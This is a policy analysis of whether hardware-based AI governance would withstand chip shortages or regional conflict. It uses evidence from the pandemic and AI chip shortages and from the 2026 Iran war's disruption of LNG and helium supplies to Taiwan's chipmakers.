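# Would compute-based AI governance survive a major supply shock or regional conflict?

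## What is compute-based AI governance, and what would it mean for it to survive a shock?

Compute-based AI governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are data-centre processors powerful enough to fall under United States export controls on advanced computing. Governments' three main instruments are licensing the export of AI chips, tracking where the chips go, and placing legal duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act sets extra obligations for developers of very large models.

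These instruments are workable because only a handful of firms make the chips, and the most important of those firms has most of its factories in Taiwan. This concentration also makes them vulnerable, because a shortage, a wave of smuggling or a war could disrupt the supply chain they depend on. It is not obvious whether the instruments would then become useless, work much as before, or become even more effective.

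### Why governments regulate chips

Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, but nobody can copy a chip that way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Outsiders can notice large training runs because they need buildings full of machines and a great deal of electricity. A government can stop a buyer from getting chips. Engineers can count the work a chip does in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers, and the total FLOP used to train a model gives a rough indication of how capable it is likely to be.

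The cost of chips further reduces the number of companies that regulators need to watch. Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022, the H100, had a release price of $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Leading projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips, and a hundred thousand would cost $3.4 billion at that price. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that regulators could therefore concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Belfield also compared chips with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both civil and military uses, each made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers.

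The argument holds only while better AI requires more compute. Belfield accepted that it would weaken if the gains from scale ran out, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Ansari adds that the concentration of chipmaking may not last, since China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign factories. These changes take years, but a shock can do damage within weeks. Where the damage occurs depends on how the supply chain is structured.

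### Who makes AI chips

American companies design most AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia accounted for about half of all the AI chips that the five largest designers had sold by the end of 2025, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second, with chips mainly for its own data centres. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, made about 6% of the chips in 2025, but its chips are weaker. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

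Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it. Nearly all of the designers have their chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes older and simpler chips, rose from 71% in the second quarter of 2025 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, when Samsung of South Korea had 6% and SMIC of China had 5%. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities remain in Taiwan.

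AI processors are of little use without fast memory beside them. Three firms make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung held 50% and 33% of the market, and the American firm Micron held 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Most of the memory then goes to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one working chip. TSMC essentially controls the main packaging method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. So even memory made in South Korea usually passes through a Taiwanese company before anyone can use it in an AI chip.

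Memory and packaging limit AI chip production more tightly than fabrication does. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Most of the rest went into products such as phones. In a shortage, TSMC could in principle shift fabrication from phones to AI, but there is little packaging or memory to shift because AI already uses almost all of both.

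Taiwanese firms also lead in assembling finished chips into servers. Foxconn alone holds roughly 40% of the world market for AI servers, according to TVBS News, and it is aiming for 50%, according to *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026). However, server assembly is less tied to Taiwan than chip fabrication is, and Foxconn has been building factories in Mexico and Texas.

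The finished chips go into data centres, mostly in the United States. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. A war that closed the factories across the Pacific would therefore leave most of the existing machines running.

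### The three instruments

Export licensing is the oldest of the instruments and has the most force behind it. A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted country or buyer must first get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The rules use measures of chip performance to decide which products need a licence. The United States and several of its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines and memory, which makes it harder for China to build substitutes. Ansari points out that the controls work only if someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power over the internet, but the controls themselves don't provide the means to do any of this.

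Chip tracking is meant to fill part of that gap. It includes registers of serial numbers, customs data, end-use checks (visits by officials to confirm that an exported item is where its licence says) and location verification (confirming where a chip is after its sale, for instance by timing signals sent to it and back). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to find and partly because so few factories make the chips. This approach fails if chips are diverted before anyone records them.

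A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law places duties on a model's developer, such as assessing risks or reporting serious incidents. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but, as Belfield explains, those abilities often come to light only after training. Developers can estimate computation beforehand. The weak point is verification. Ansari found that the EU and US schemes both relied on self-reported figures from developers or cloud companies, with no independent technical means of checking them.

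Each instrument leans on conditions that a crisis could remove.

| | Supply | Networks | Officials | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | Few firms, all within reach of US or allied law, make the best chips | Cloud companies can identify customers who rent chips from abroad | Licensing staff can judge buyers, and agents can follow up | The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan apply matching limits |
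| Chip tracking | Chips get an identity at the factory and cannot vanish on the way out | Remote checks can reach the chip; inspections do not need this | Inspectors can travel and get through the door | Host countries admit inspectors and share customs records |
| Compute thresholds | Training a leading model takes more chips than a small group can gather | Training stays in a few large clusters and does not scatter across the internet | Regulators can test what developers report | Other countries set similar duties, so that moving abroad gains little |

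### Chips in use and chips on the way

How a shock would affect these instruments depends largely on the difference between the installed base (chips already in use) and the flow of new chips from factories. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million was running, assuming a chip takes around three months to go from sale to operation.

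Epoch AI finds that the computing power the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth continues steadily at that rate and few chips retire, chips less than a year old make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of total computing power, and chips less than two years old make up 84%. A complete halt in production would therefore leave the world with a large stock of fairly new chips that would not soon become useless. Developers have kept using a given chip to train leading models for a median of 3.9 years after its release, and they mostly stopped because something better had arrived, which would not happen in a halt.

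The halt also wouldn't reach buyers immediately. Factories make the processor about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Shipments could therefore continue for nearly four months if only fabrication stopped, or about two months if packaging stopped too.

Export licensing lets BIS block new shipments of chips, but BIS cannot recall chips that have already reached a data centre in China. If chip production stopped, there would be little left to license, and the location of existing chips, most of which are in the United States, would matter far more than any export rule.

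Compute thresholds govern how developers use chips that are already installed. A company can cross a threshold with chips it bought two years earlier, so its duties do not depend on whether chip factories are open. Enforcement, however, might depend on new supply. Belfield proposed that governments reward compliance with access to the newest chips. A shortage would make that reward more valuable, but governments could not offer it if no new chips were available.

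Chip tracking can cover both existing and new chips, but not equally well. Inspectors can count chips of any age. According to Scher and Thiergart, checks that rely on features inside the chip mostly need new hardware or an extra processor beside the old, although Ansari notes that the H100 already contains secure circuitry that could support a simple version. Based on the growth figures above, a tracking feature fitted to every new chip from today would cover about 60% of the world's computing power within a year and 84% within two. If factories stopped production after three months, coverage would stay at roughly a fifth.

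### What counts as surviving, and what counts as a shock

A rule survives in law if governments keep it in force instead of repealing it, suspending it or bargaining it away. It survives in operation if the authorities can still carry it out, which takes staff, information, working networks and access to the places where the chips are. It survives in purpose if it still achieves its aim. For export licensing, that means holding a rival's computing power well below the level it would otherwise reach. Chip tracking has to locate chips reliably enough for officials to act on the results. Thresholds have to bring the riskiest models to a government's attention in time for someone to examine them.

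Even in calm times, a rule's legal status can differ from how well it works in practice. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required US developers to report very large training runs. Ansari judges that it showed such reporting to be administratively workable, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Export controls stayed in force, but smugglers still brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

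Survival in purpose is the hardest to judge, because it requires comparing what happens with what would have happened in the same crisis without the rule. If a war cut off everyone's chips, China's supply would shrink even if BIS refused no licences, so it would be a mistake to credit the controls with the result.

The shocks come in three kinds: scarcity, a surge in diversion, and loss of access to a region. Scarcity means that demand exceeds supply for months or years while trade otherwise continues. A moderate version is already here. In November 2026, Foxconn warned that chips, memory and key parts were in short supply, and that demand might keep exceeding supply even as new capacity opened, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). A surge in diversion is a rapid rise in the number of legally sold chips that reach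 buyers or countries not allowed to have them, faster than investigators can respond. It can happen even when factories are running normally. Loss of access means that war, a blockade or a closed border cuts off what is in a region. Losing Taiwan would severely restrict the supply of new chips, while losing a region full of data centres would remove part of the installed base. A pandemic that grounded flights would leave the chips in place but keep inspectors from reaching them.

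One kind of shock can set off another. Losing Taiwan's chip supply would cause shortages everywhere, which would raise the price smugglers can charge. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the current chip shortage makes action against smuggling more urgent, and that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied companies.

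## What did the chip shortages of 2020–2023 and 2025–2026 show?

Chips have run seriously short twice since 2020. The pandemic shortage of 2020–2023 mostly affected old, cheap designs used in products such as cars and medical devices. The AI shortage, which began in 2025 and was still going on in December 2026, affects the most advanced processors and memory, including the AI chips that governments control. Most factories kept running through both shortages, so neither involved losing access to a region. Both are still useful evidence about which buyers get chips when there are too few, and how much a government can find out in time to act.

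### How the pandemic shortage began

Chip supply was already tight before 2020. Chipmakers had trouble getting equipment to make older kinds of chips, while electric cars and 5G networks were raising demand, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). When car plants closed for about eight weeks early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled their chip orders, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Automotive IC Shortage Drags On* (2021). Meanwhile, demand for personal electronics rose sharply, and many chipmakers switched production to meet it, according to Electronics360.

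Car sales then recovered, but other customers had taken the capacity. A buyer that cancelled an order lost its place in line, and carmakers had little leverage to get it back. WardsAuto's *Chip Shortage Stress Testing Supply Chain* estimated that carmakers made up about 10% of world chip demand, while phones alone took nearly half. Chip factories could not serve everyone, even though they ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for machinery that needs regular maintenance.

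Because the supply chain had no slack left, local disruptions affected buyers worldwide. An ice storm in Texas in February 2021 forced Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut plants for days, and a fire damaged a Renesas Electronics plant in Naka, Japan. Taiwan had its worst drought in over half a century. Leading chipmakers there depended on water trucks to keep producing, according to GAO's *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency. COVID-19 outbreaks closed other factories.

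The average lead time between ordering a chip and receiving it rose from 13.6 weeks in May 2020 to 27.1 weeks in May 2022, according to the trading firm Susquehanna. fDi Intelligence printed these figures as days, but Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief* confirms that the unit is weeks. Some parts took much longer. In October 2021, carmakers were waiting 38 weeks for microcontrollers, the small processors that run individual functions in a car, compared with a healthy wait of 9 to 12 weeks, according to The Edge Markets.

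Long waits also led some customers to build up stocks or place the same order twice, so nobody could tell how many chips they really needed. Evertiq's *Chip lead times increased in April* reported a 2021 warning from Susquehanna's analyst that the industry might already be starting to ship more chips than its customers would use.

Carmakers lost the most output. S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) estimated that the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, 3 million in 2022 and 524,000 in the first half of 2023, or about 13 million in all. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave a lower figure of nearly 8 million for 2021 and cited analysts who estimated the lost revenue at over $210 billion. Other industries suffered too. One medical device maker told GAO that its lead times had grown from 56–84 days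 in 2019 to over a year in 2021.

How much the accidents contributed is disputed. In *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect*, Hutcheson (2026) looked at nine past disasters in the chip industry, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity for a packaging material. Chip sales over the following year stayed slightly above their long-run average. Hutcheson concluded that chipmakers handle such shocks well and blamed the 2021 car plant closures on poor planning by carmakers. This is a good reason not to assume that every fire or storm causes a crisis. But total sales don't show who received the chips, and they can remain steady while an entire industry goes without.

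### What the US government could find out

In early 2021 the Commerce Department met with industry to learn where the chips were going, but many companies refused to share business data, according to Fortune (2021). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then turned to a voluntary questionnaire, partly to look for hoarding. She warned companies that she might force them to answer under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president emergency powers over industry.

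The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, ran the survey. It first had to ask the White House budget office for emergency clearance because the normal approval process for collecting information would have taken too long (Borman, 2021, *Emergency Approval request letter for OMB*). BIS published the questions on 24 September 2021 in its *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021), with answers due by 8 November.

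BIS asked sellers for each scarce product's recent sales, manufacturing and packaging locations, and three largest customers. It also asked about their stocks, their lead times and how they allocated supply when demand exceeded capacity. It asked buyers which chips were hardest to get, how many of those they expected to receive over the next six months, and what share of their orders went through distributors.

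The Taipei Times (2021) reported that the request caused particular difficulty in Taiwan. Large chipmakers everywhere had signed strict non-disclosure agreements with their customers. An analyst quoted in *Computer chip makers can't share all the data the U.S. wants* (Northam, 2021) said that Commerce had agreed to accept less specific data, so a chipmaker could give the type of company it sold to and leave out the name. Raimondo called the heads of the major producers, and by the day of the deadline all of them had promised to comply, according to Bloomberg.

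More than 150 companies responded, including nearly every major chipmaker, and Commerce published its findings in January 2022. Demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and the main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. The worst shortages were in microcontrollers, analog chips and optical chips made with old processes, many with features 40 to 250 nanometres wide. Today's most advanced chips are made with processes called 3 and 2 nanometres.

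The best-known finding, from the US Commerce Department, is that buyers' median inventory of the products they had the most trouble getting fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* put the number of these products at 160, and Knight noted in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* that the median came from 25 companies. It is therefore weak evidence about chip stocks in general.

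Commerce found no evidence of hoarding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days*. This is weak evidence that nobody was hoarding, because a company with a secret stockpile had good reason not to fill in a voluntary form. Some companies didn't respond, and Commerce was still pursuing them when it published the results.

There is even less evidence on brokers, who buy chips and resell them outside manufacturers' authorised channels. Commerce said it would look into claims of unusually high prices for the scarcest chips, but its published summary contains no figures on brokers' prices or sales. It also contains nothing on counterfeits, although desperate buyers are likely to turn to both brokers and counterfeits. Anyone trying to stop diversion would want to know about this part of the market.

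The survey was also slow. Commerce warned that closing an overseas factory for two or three weeks could stop production at an American plant with three to five days of stock. Yet four months passed between publishing the survey questions and publishing the results. The survey helped the government understand which kinds of chip were scarce and why, but officials could not have used it to learn of a new disruption before it affected factories.

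GAO's interviews with 17 experts in 2022 showed how hard it would be to get better supply chain data. Several wanted companies to voluntarily share data about their suppliers' suppliers. Some thought the government should not demand proprietary information, and two believed it could map the industry without such information, but a Commerce official said the department needed proprietary data to understand the supply chain. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* later proposed a permanent centre for chip market data, modelled on the US agency that publishes energy statistics. With such a centre, the government could at least avoid starting from scratch in each crisis.

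AI chips should be easier to track than microcontrollers because so few companies design them. BIS could learn about most new AI chips from a handful of firms. But those firms' order books would not show where a chip ended up after several resales. The 2021 survey did not ask for serial numbers or the locations of individual chips, and a list of each product's three largest customers would miss the small trading companies a smuggler might use.

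### Why AI chips and memory ran short

The pandemic shortage helped cause the AI shortage. Chipmakers expanded to meet the inflated orders of 2021, then lost money when demand fell short. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) finds that TSMC and the major memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the AI boom had started. Memory companies were especially cautious because earlier booms and busts had reduced their number from over 20 in the 1990s to three today. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so these decisions limited how many chips the industry could make in 2026.

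Meanwhile, demand for AI grew much faster than chipmakers had planned for. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. Electricity was the usual obstacle to new AI data centres in 2024 and 2025, but by early 2026 companies were more often short of chips.

High-bandwidth memory spread the shortage to ordinary electronics. It is made of stacked DRAM, the standard working memory in phones, PCs and servers, but each gigabyte takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM. Each new generation of AI chips also contains more of it. When memory makers produce more for AI, they have much less capacity for everything else.

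Advanced packaging was the tightest constraint in 2023. TSMC has since added a lot of capacity, and by spring 2026 CNAS considered packaging less of a problem than wafers and memory. Even so, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging.

Processor fabrication then ran short as well. TSMC was using about 70% of its capacity for 3-nanometre chips in early 2025 and around 100% from late 2025, sometimes going higher by delaying maintenance. AI companies had previously been able to outbid phone makers for space in these factories, but some production lines now had little capacity left to take. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The Iran war of 2026 added worries about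 helium, which chip factories use.

Memory prices rose most. CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025, and prices of flash memory, used for storage, by over 300%. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier while shipments rose only about 4%, so revenue per unit was about 4.5 times as high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory takes up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take up 68% in 2027.

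Old AI chips became more valuable too. By spring 2026, renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips come out. Meta decided to keep some older data centres open longer because it could not get new servers fast enough. This supports the expectation that chips already in use would stay useful if new supply stopped.

Forecasters disagree on when the shortage will end. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, far more slowly than before. But industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Such a large fall in total output seems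 unlikely, since shipments were still growing in the third quarter. The 30–50% drop is more plausible as a forecast of the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

### Who got the scarce chips

In both shortages, sellers chose which customers to supply. Carmakers got low priority in 2021 because they had cancelled orders and were small customers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that in the AI shortage, Nvidia and Apple have taken most of TSMC's advanced fabrication and packaging capacity, while Amazon's chip unit has recently gained more. CNAS reports that TSMC reserved capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapsed. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google.

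Memory makers favoured servers over phones and PCs because AI customers were more profitable. Many large buyers had signed long-term agreements. Some of these agreements limit price rises, so a few server customers pay less than the market rate, according to TrendForce research reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). The agreements leave less memory for the companies that assemble modules for smaller customers, and *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) predicted that the imbalance would get worse in 2027.

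Private contracts have already settled who gets the newest chips, sometimes years ahead. TSMC's customers have booked all of its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. This is a problem for Belfield's idea of rewarding compliant companies with the newest chips, because a government would have to override some of those contracts to give a company earlier access.

The Defense Production Act lets the US government do this for national defence. Two of GAO's experts thought it could work in an emergency, though not over the long term. Another warned that any chips the military gained would come at the expense of another customer, perhaps a maker of lifesaving equipment. Several opposed having the government allocate chips to industry generally. One argued that officials could not react fast enough, and another that chips are too specialised to move between industries. This last objection is weaker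 for AI chips, because many companies can use the same Nvidia processor.

### Whether scarcity strengthens the case for export controls

CNAS argues that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. The argument assumes that total production is more or less fixed in the short term, and that AI chips of different generations compete for the same wafers, memory and packaging. To counter smuggling, CNAS wants a legal requirement for location verification on exported AI chips. It also proposes allowing only approved chip designers to buy high-bandwidth memory, which few companies legitimately need in raw form. CNAS does not want to restrict exports to allies, since most of those chips go to data centres that American companies are building abroad.

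Its best evidence is that Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity from the H200, an older AI chip, to its newer Vera Rubin chips in March 2026, after uncertainty over regulations stalled H200 sales to China. OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered Vera Rubin chips. The move shows that the trade-off is real for licensed sales, although it need not be one for one. Newer chips carry more memory, so the memory in one exported H200 would not be enough for one Vera Rubin.

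The case also shows that export controls cost the seller less during a shortage. Nvidia lost its Chinese orders but had other customers waiting for the same factory space. In a glut, a refused licence would leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a much stronger reason to lobby against the rules.

CNAS's argument is less convincing for smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about 3% of the computing power of all AI chips sold. Stopping all of them would hardly have eased the shortage in the United States, but it would have mattered far more in China, where they made up a much larger share of the total. The stronger reason to act against smuggling is therefore still to limit what China can do with AI.

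Supporters of chip sales to China reply that limited exports keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and slow the growth of Chinese competitors. CNAS answers that Beijing is already spending billions on its own chip industry and that buying chips does not create lasting dependence. The shortage does little to settle this disagreement. It makes the immediate drawbacks of exporting worse, but the long-term benefit depends on whether Chinese companies would otherwise buy more from Huawei and how quickly Huawei's chips would improve as a result.

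The US government has tried to avoid the trade-off. BIS allows H200 sales to China if the exporter certifies that the sales will not divert capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company could honestly certify this while all AI chips draw on the same limited supplies. The certification might be credible for chips already in a warehouse, or if some production lines stood idle, but TSMC's most advanced lines were full.

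### Comparing the two shortages

| | Pandemic shortage, 2020–2023 | AI shortage, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What ran short | Mainly older chips, such as microcontrollers and analog chips | AI processors, advanced packaging and memory |
| Main cause | Cancelled orders, a jump in demand for electronics, then factory closures | AI demand growing faster than companies could build factories |
| Who waited | Carmakers and makers of medical devices, among others | Phone and PC makers, smaller memory buyers and many AI companies |
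| US controls on AI chips | Broad controls only from October 2022 | In force, with some sales to China allowed |

The pandemic shortage provides almost no evidence about whether export licensing for AI chips can withstand scarcity, because lead times were already falling when the October 2022 controls came in. It is better evidence about what information governments have and about the politics of a shortage. The Biden administration sent out its questionnaire under pressure from carmakers, who had idle plants and furloughed workers. A lack of chips costing a few dollars each can stop a car plant, which is also why the later dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, alarmed the car industry.

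The 2025–2026 AI chip shortage is a more direct test, and export licensing has survived it in law. But the United States allowed H200 sales to China while American companies were complaining that they could not get enough chips, so scarcity does not necessarily make governments stricter. The shortage alone also does not show how much the controls held China back, because buyers everywhere were struggling to get AI chips in 2026.

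The two kinds of shortage may also merge. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026, AI demand was straining factories that make older chips, and those factories were raising prices. If carmakers run short again, governments could face pressure to put ordinary manufacturing ahead of AI, or to avoid any trade dispute that might further reduce their chip supply.

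Neither shortage involved a sudden loss of supply. AI chip production kept growing throughout 2025 and 2026, and Nvidia could give up its Chinese orders because it could redirect TSMC's capacity to chips for other customers. If TSMC's factories stopped, Nvidia would have no capacity to redirect, and an export ban would not free up any new chips for American buyers.

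## What did the Iran war of 2026 do to chips and data centres?

The Iran war is the closest thing so far to a real test of compute-based AI governance in a regional conflict. It cut off about 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas. Strikes also hit data centres in two Gulf states friendly to the United States. Even so, there is no sign that production of advanced chips fell.

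### How the war unfolded

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Iran responded by attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and traffic through it almost stopped. Before the war, ships carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) through the strait, much of it from Qatar.

On 2 March, days into the war, the state company QatarEnergy halted production of LNG "and associated products" after attacks on two industrial sites, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that this removed around 19% of global LNG supply. Further strikes in mid-March reduced Qatar's LNG export capacity by about 17%, and QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years. One of the two production lines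 at Pearl, a plant that turns gas into liquid products such as lubricants, was likely to be out of service for at least a year. S&P Global reported that the Pearl outage alone would result in the loss of about 310 million cubic feet of helium.

A ceasefire on 8 April did not reopen the strait, and five days later the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The United States said it had lifted its blockade the next day, and oil tankers sailed through the strait again, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). A source quoted in Middle East Online's *QatarEnergy says could reach full LNG output in one month* (2026) said everything except two damaged production lines could be running within a month, and that the main difficulty would be getting ships in to load. Most of Qatar's LNG capacity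 had therefore survived the attacks, and its recovery depended more on a safe shipping route than on repairs.

The deal collapsed on 8 July after Iran struck more merchant ships, and the US resumed its blockade on 14 July. The strait was still largely shut in late August, according to Fortune (2026). CP24 (2026) reported that Washington had left the talks and turned to economic pressure. By mid-October, oil shipments through Hormuz had recovered to roughly 82% of pre-war levels, but attacks on ships continued. In early November the two governments were negotiating through mediators, and Iran offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States met its demands, according to Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026). The conflict was still unresolved at the start of December.

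### Gas for Taiwan's power stations

Taiwan makes nearly half of its electricity from LNG. According to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, a memo by Simorre (2026) for the French research institute Ifri, Taiwan bought 34% of its LNG from Qatar in 2025, so Qatari gas produced about 16% of the island's electricity. Taiwan stores only about 11 days' worth of LNG. If it had not replaced the Qatari cargoes and had kept using gas at its normal rate, that stock would have covered the shortfall for about 32 days (11/0.34).

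CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, bought replacement cargoes from the United States, Australia and other producers. Some of the ships had been bound for Japan and South Korea. Simorre writes that those countries reportedly agreed to the change, partly because they wanted Taiwan to keep making chips. By early April the government had secured enough gas for April and May and was completing its purchases for June.

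Taiwan's economics ministry expected CPC to spend an extra $6.5 billion on gas and oil by June or July. In April, CPC raised the price it charged power stations by almost 42%. Taipower, the state electricity company, estimated that this would cost it an extra $315 million a month. With local elections due in November, the government chose not to pass Taipower's extra costs on to consumers. It also defended a plan to put $11 billion of new capital into CPC over four years.

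Chip factories therefore had steady power, and taxpayers covered much of the extra cost. Simorre warns that the losses leave CPC and Taipower with less money for gas storage and a stronger grid, which Taiwan would need in a worse crisis. The government also asked for a temporary increase in output at a coal plant, and Taipower applied to renew the licence of a nuclear plant that had closed in 2025. Industry sources thought a nuclear restart would take from several months to a year and a half, too long to help in a sudden emergency.

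CPC's solution depended on tankers being able to reach Taiwan. In a blockade, redirecting cargoes would not help, and the 11 days of storage would have to replace all imported gas rather than a third of it.

### Helium for chip factories

Helium is a by-product of some natural gas fields, so when Qatar stopped processing gas it also stopped producing helium. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and to find leaks in their equipment, and they have no practical substitute. The physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might replace it for some uses but could cost 10,000 times as much.

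Taiwan was more exposed than any other major buyer. It got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Simorre puts the share for helium at 86%. The two figures measure almost the same thing, because the rare gases in the customs category are overwhelmingly helium. Qatar became dominant partly because its gas fields are rich in helium and its costs are low. Taiwanese companies saved money by buying there and became more dependent on one shipping route.

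Several things kept the factories supplied. The world had a surplus of helium when the war began, according to Scientific American. Large chipmakers had long-term contracts with gas companies, which could send them helium from elsewhere or from storage. Linde, the largest of those companies, had opened a cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet, nearly ten times the helium that QatarEnergy expected to lose from the Pearl outage. TSMC had also expanded its recycling after a helium shortage in 2021, and recovery rates now reach 80–90%.

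Chipmakers' ability to pay also mattered. In June, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) quoted a Moody's analyst who estimated that chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium. If Qatar supplies 30%, the remaining 70% is still almost three times what chipmakers need, so they could keep running as long as they outbid other users. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war, but helium is such a small part of the cost of an advanced chip that TSMC could easily pay. Other users, such as hospitals with MRI scanners, generally can't match those prices.

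By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). In 2025 the United States had supplied only about 4% of Taiwan's helium. China temporarily banned helium exports in July, removing another source, though it had supplied only about 5% of Taiwan's imports.

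The switch kept factories open, but it also made the chip industry in all three countries more dependent on the United States. The US government has less control over helium than it once did, because it sold the federal helium reserve in 2024. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it would add helium to its list of critical materials. The head of Taiwan's semiconductor industry association has suggested that Taiwan build its own helium reserve, as many countries do with oil.

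### Whether chip production fell

TSMC told Simorre in April that it had seen no significant impact, and said in June that it did not expect any. Petroni and Orru reported similar statements from Infineon and STMicroelectronics, two large European chipmakers. SK Hynix, the biggest maker of high-bandwidth memory, said early in the war that there was almost no chance of the shortage affecting it.

Companies have a reason to reassure customers and investors, so these statements alone would not be enough. But they are consistent with the continued growth in DRAM shipments and AI chip production. In November, Marketplace quoted a chemistry professor, Sophia Hayes, who had not heard of any company shutting a plant over helium, even though Qatar's supply was still cut off. The helium shortage might have slowed growth slightly, but none of these companies reported that.

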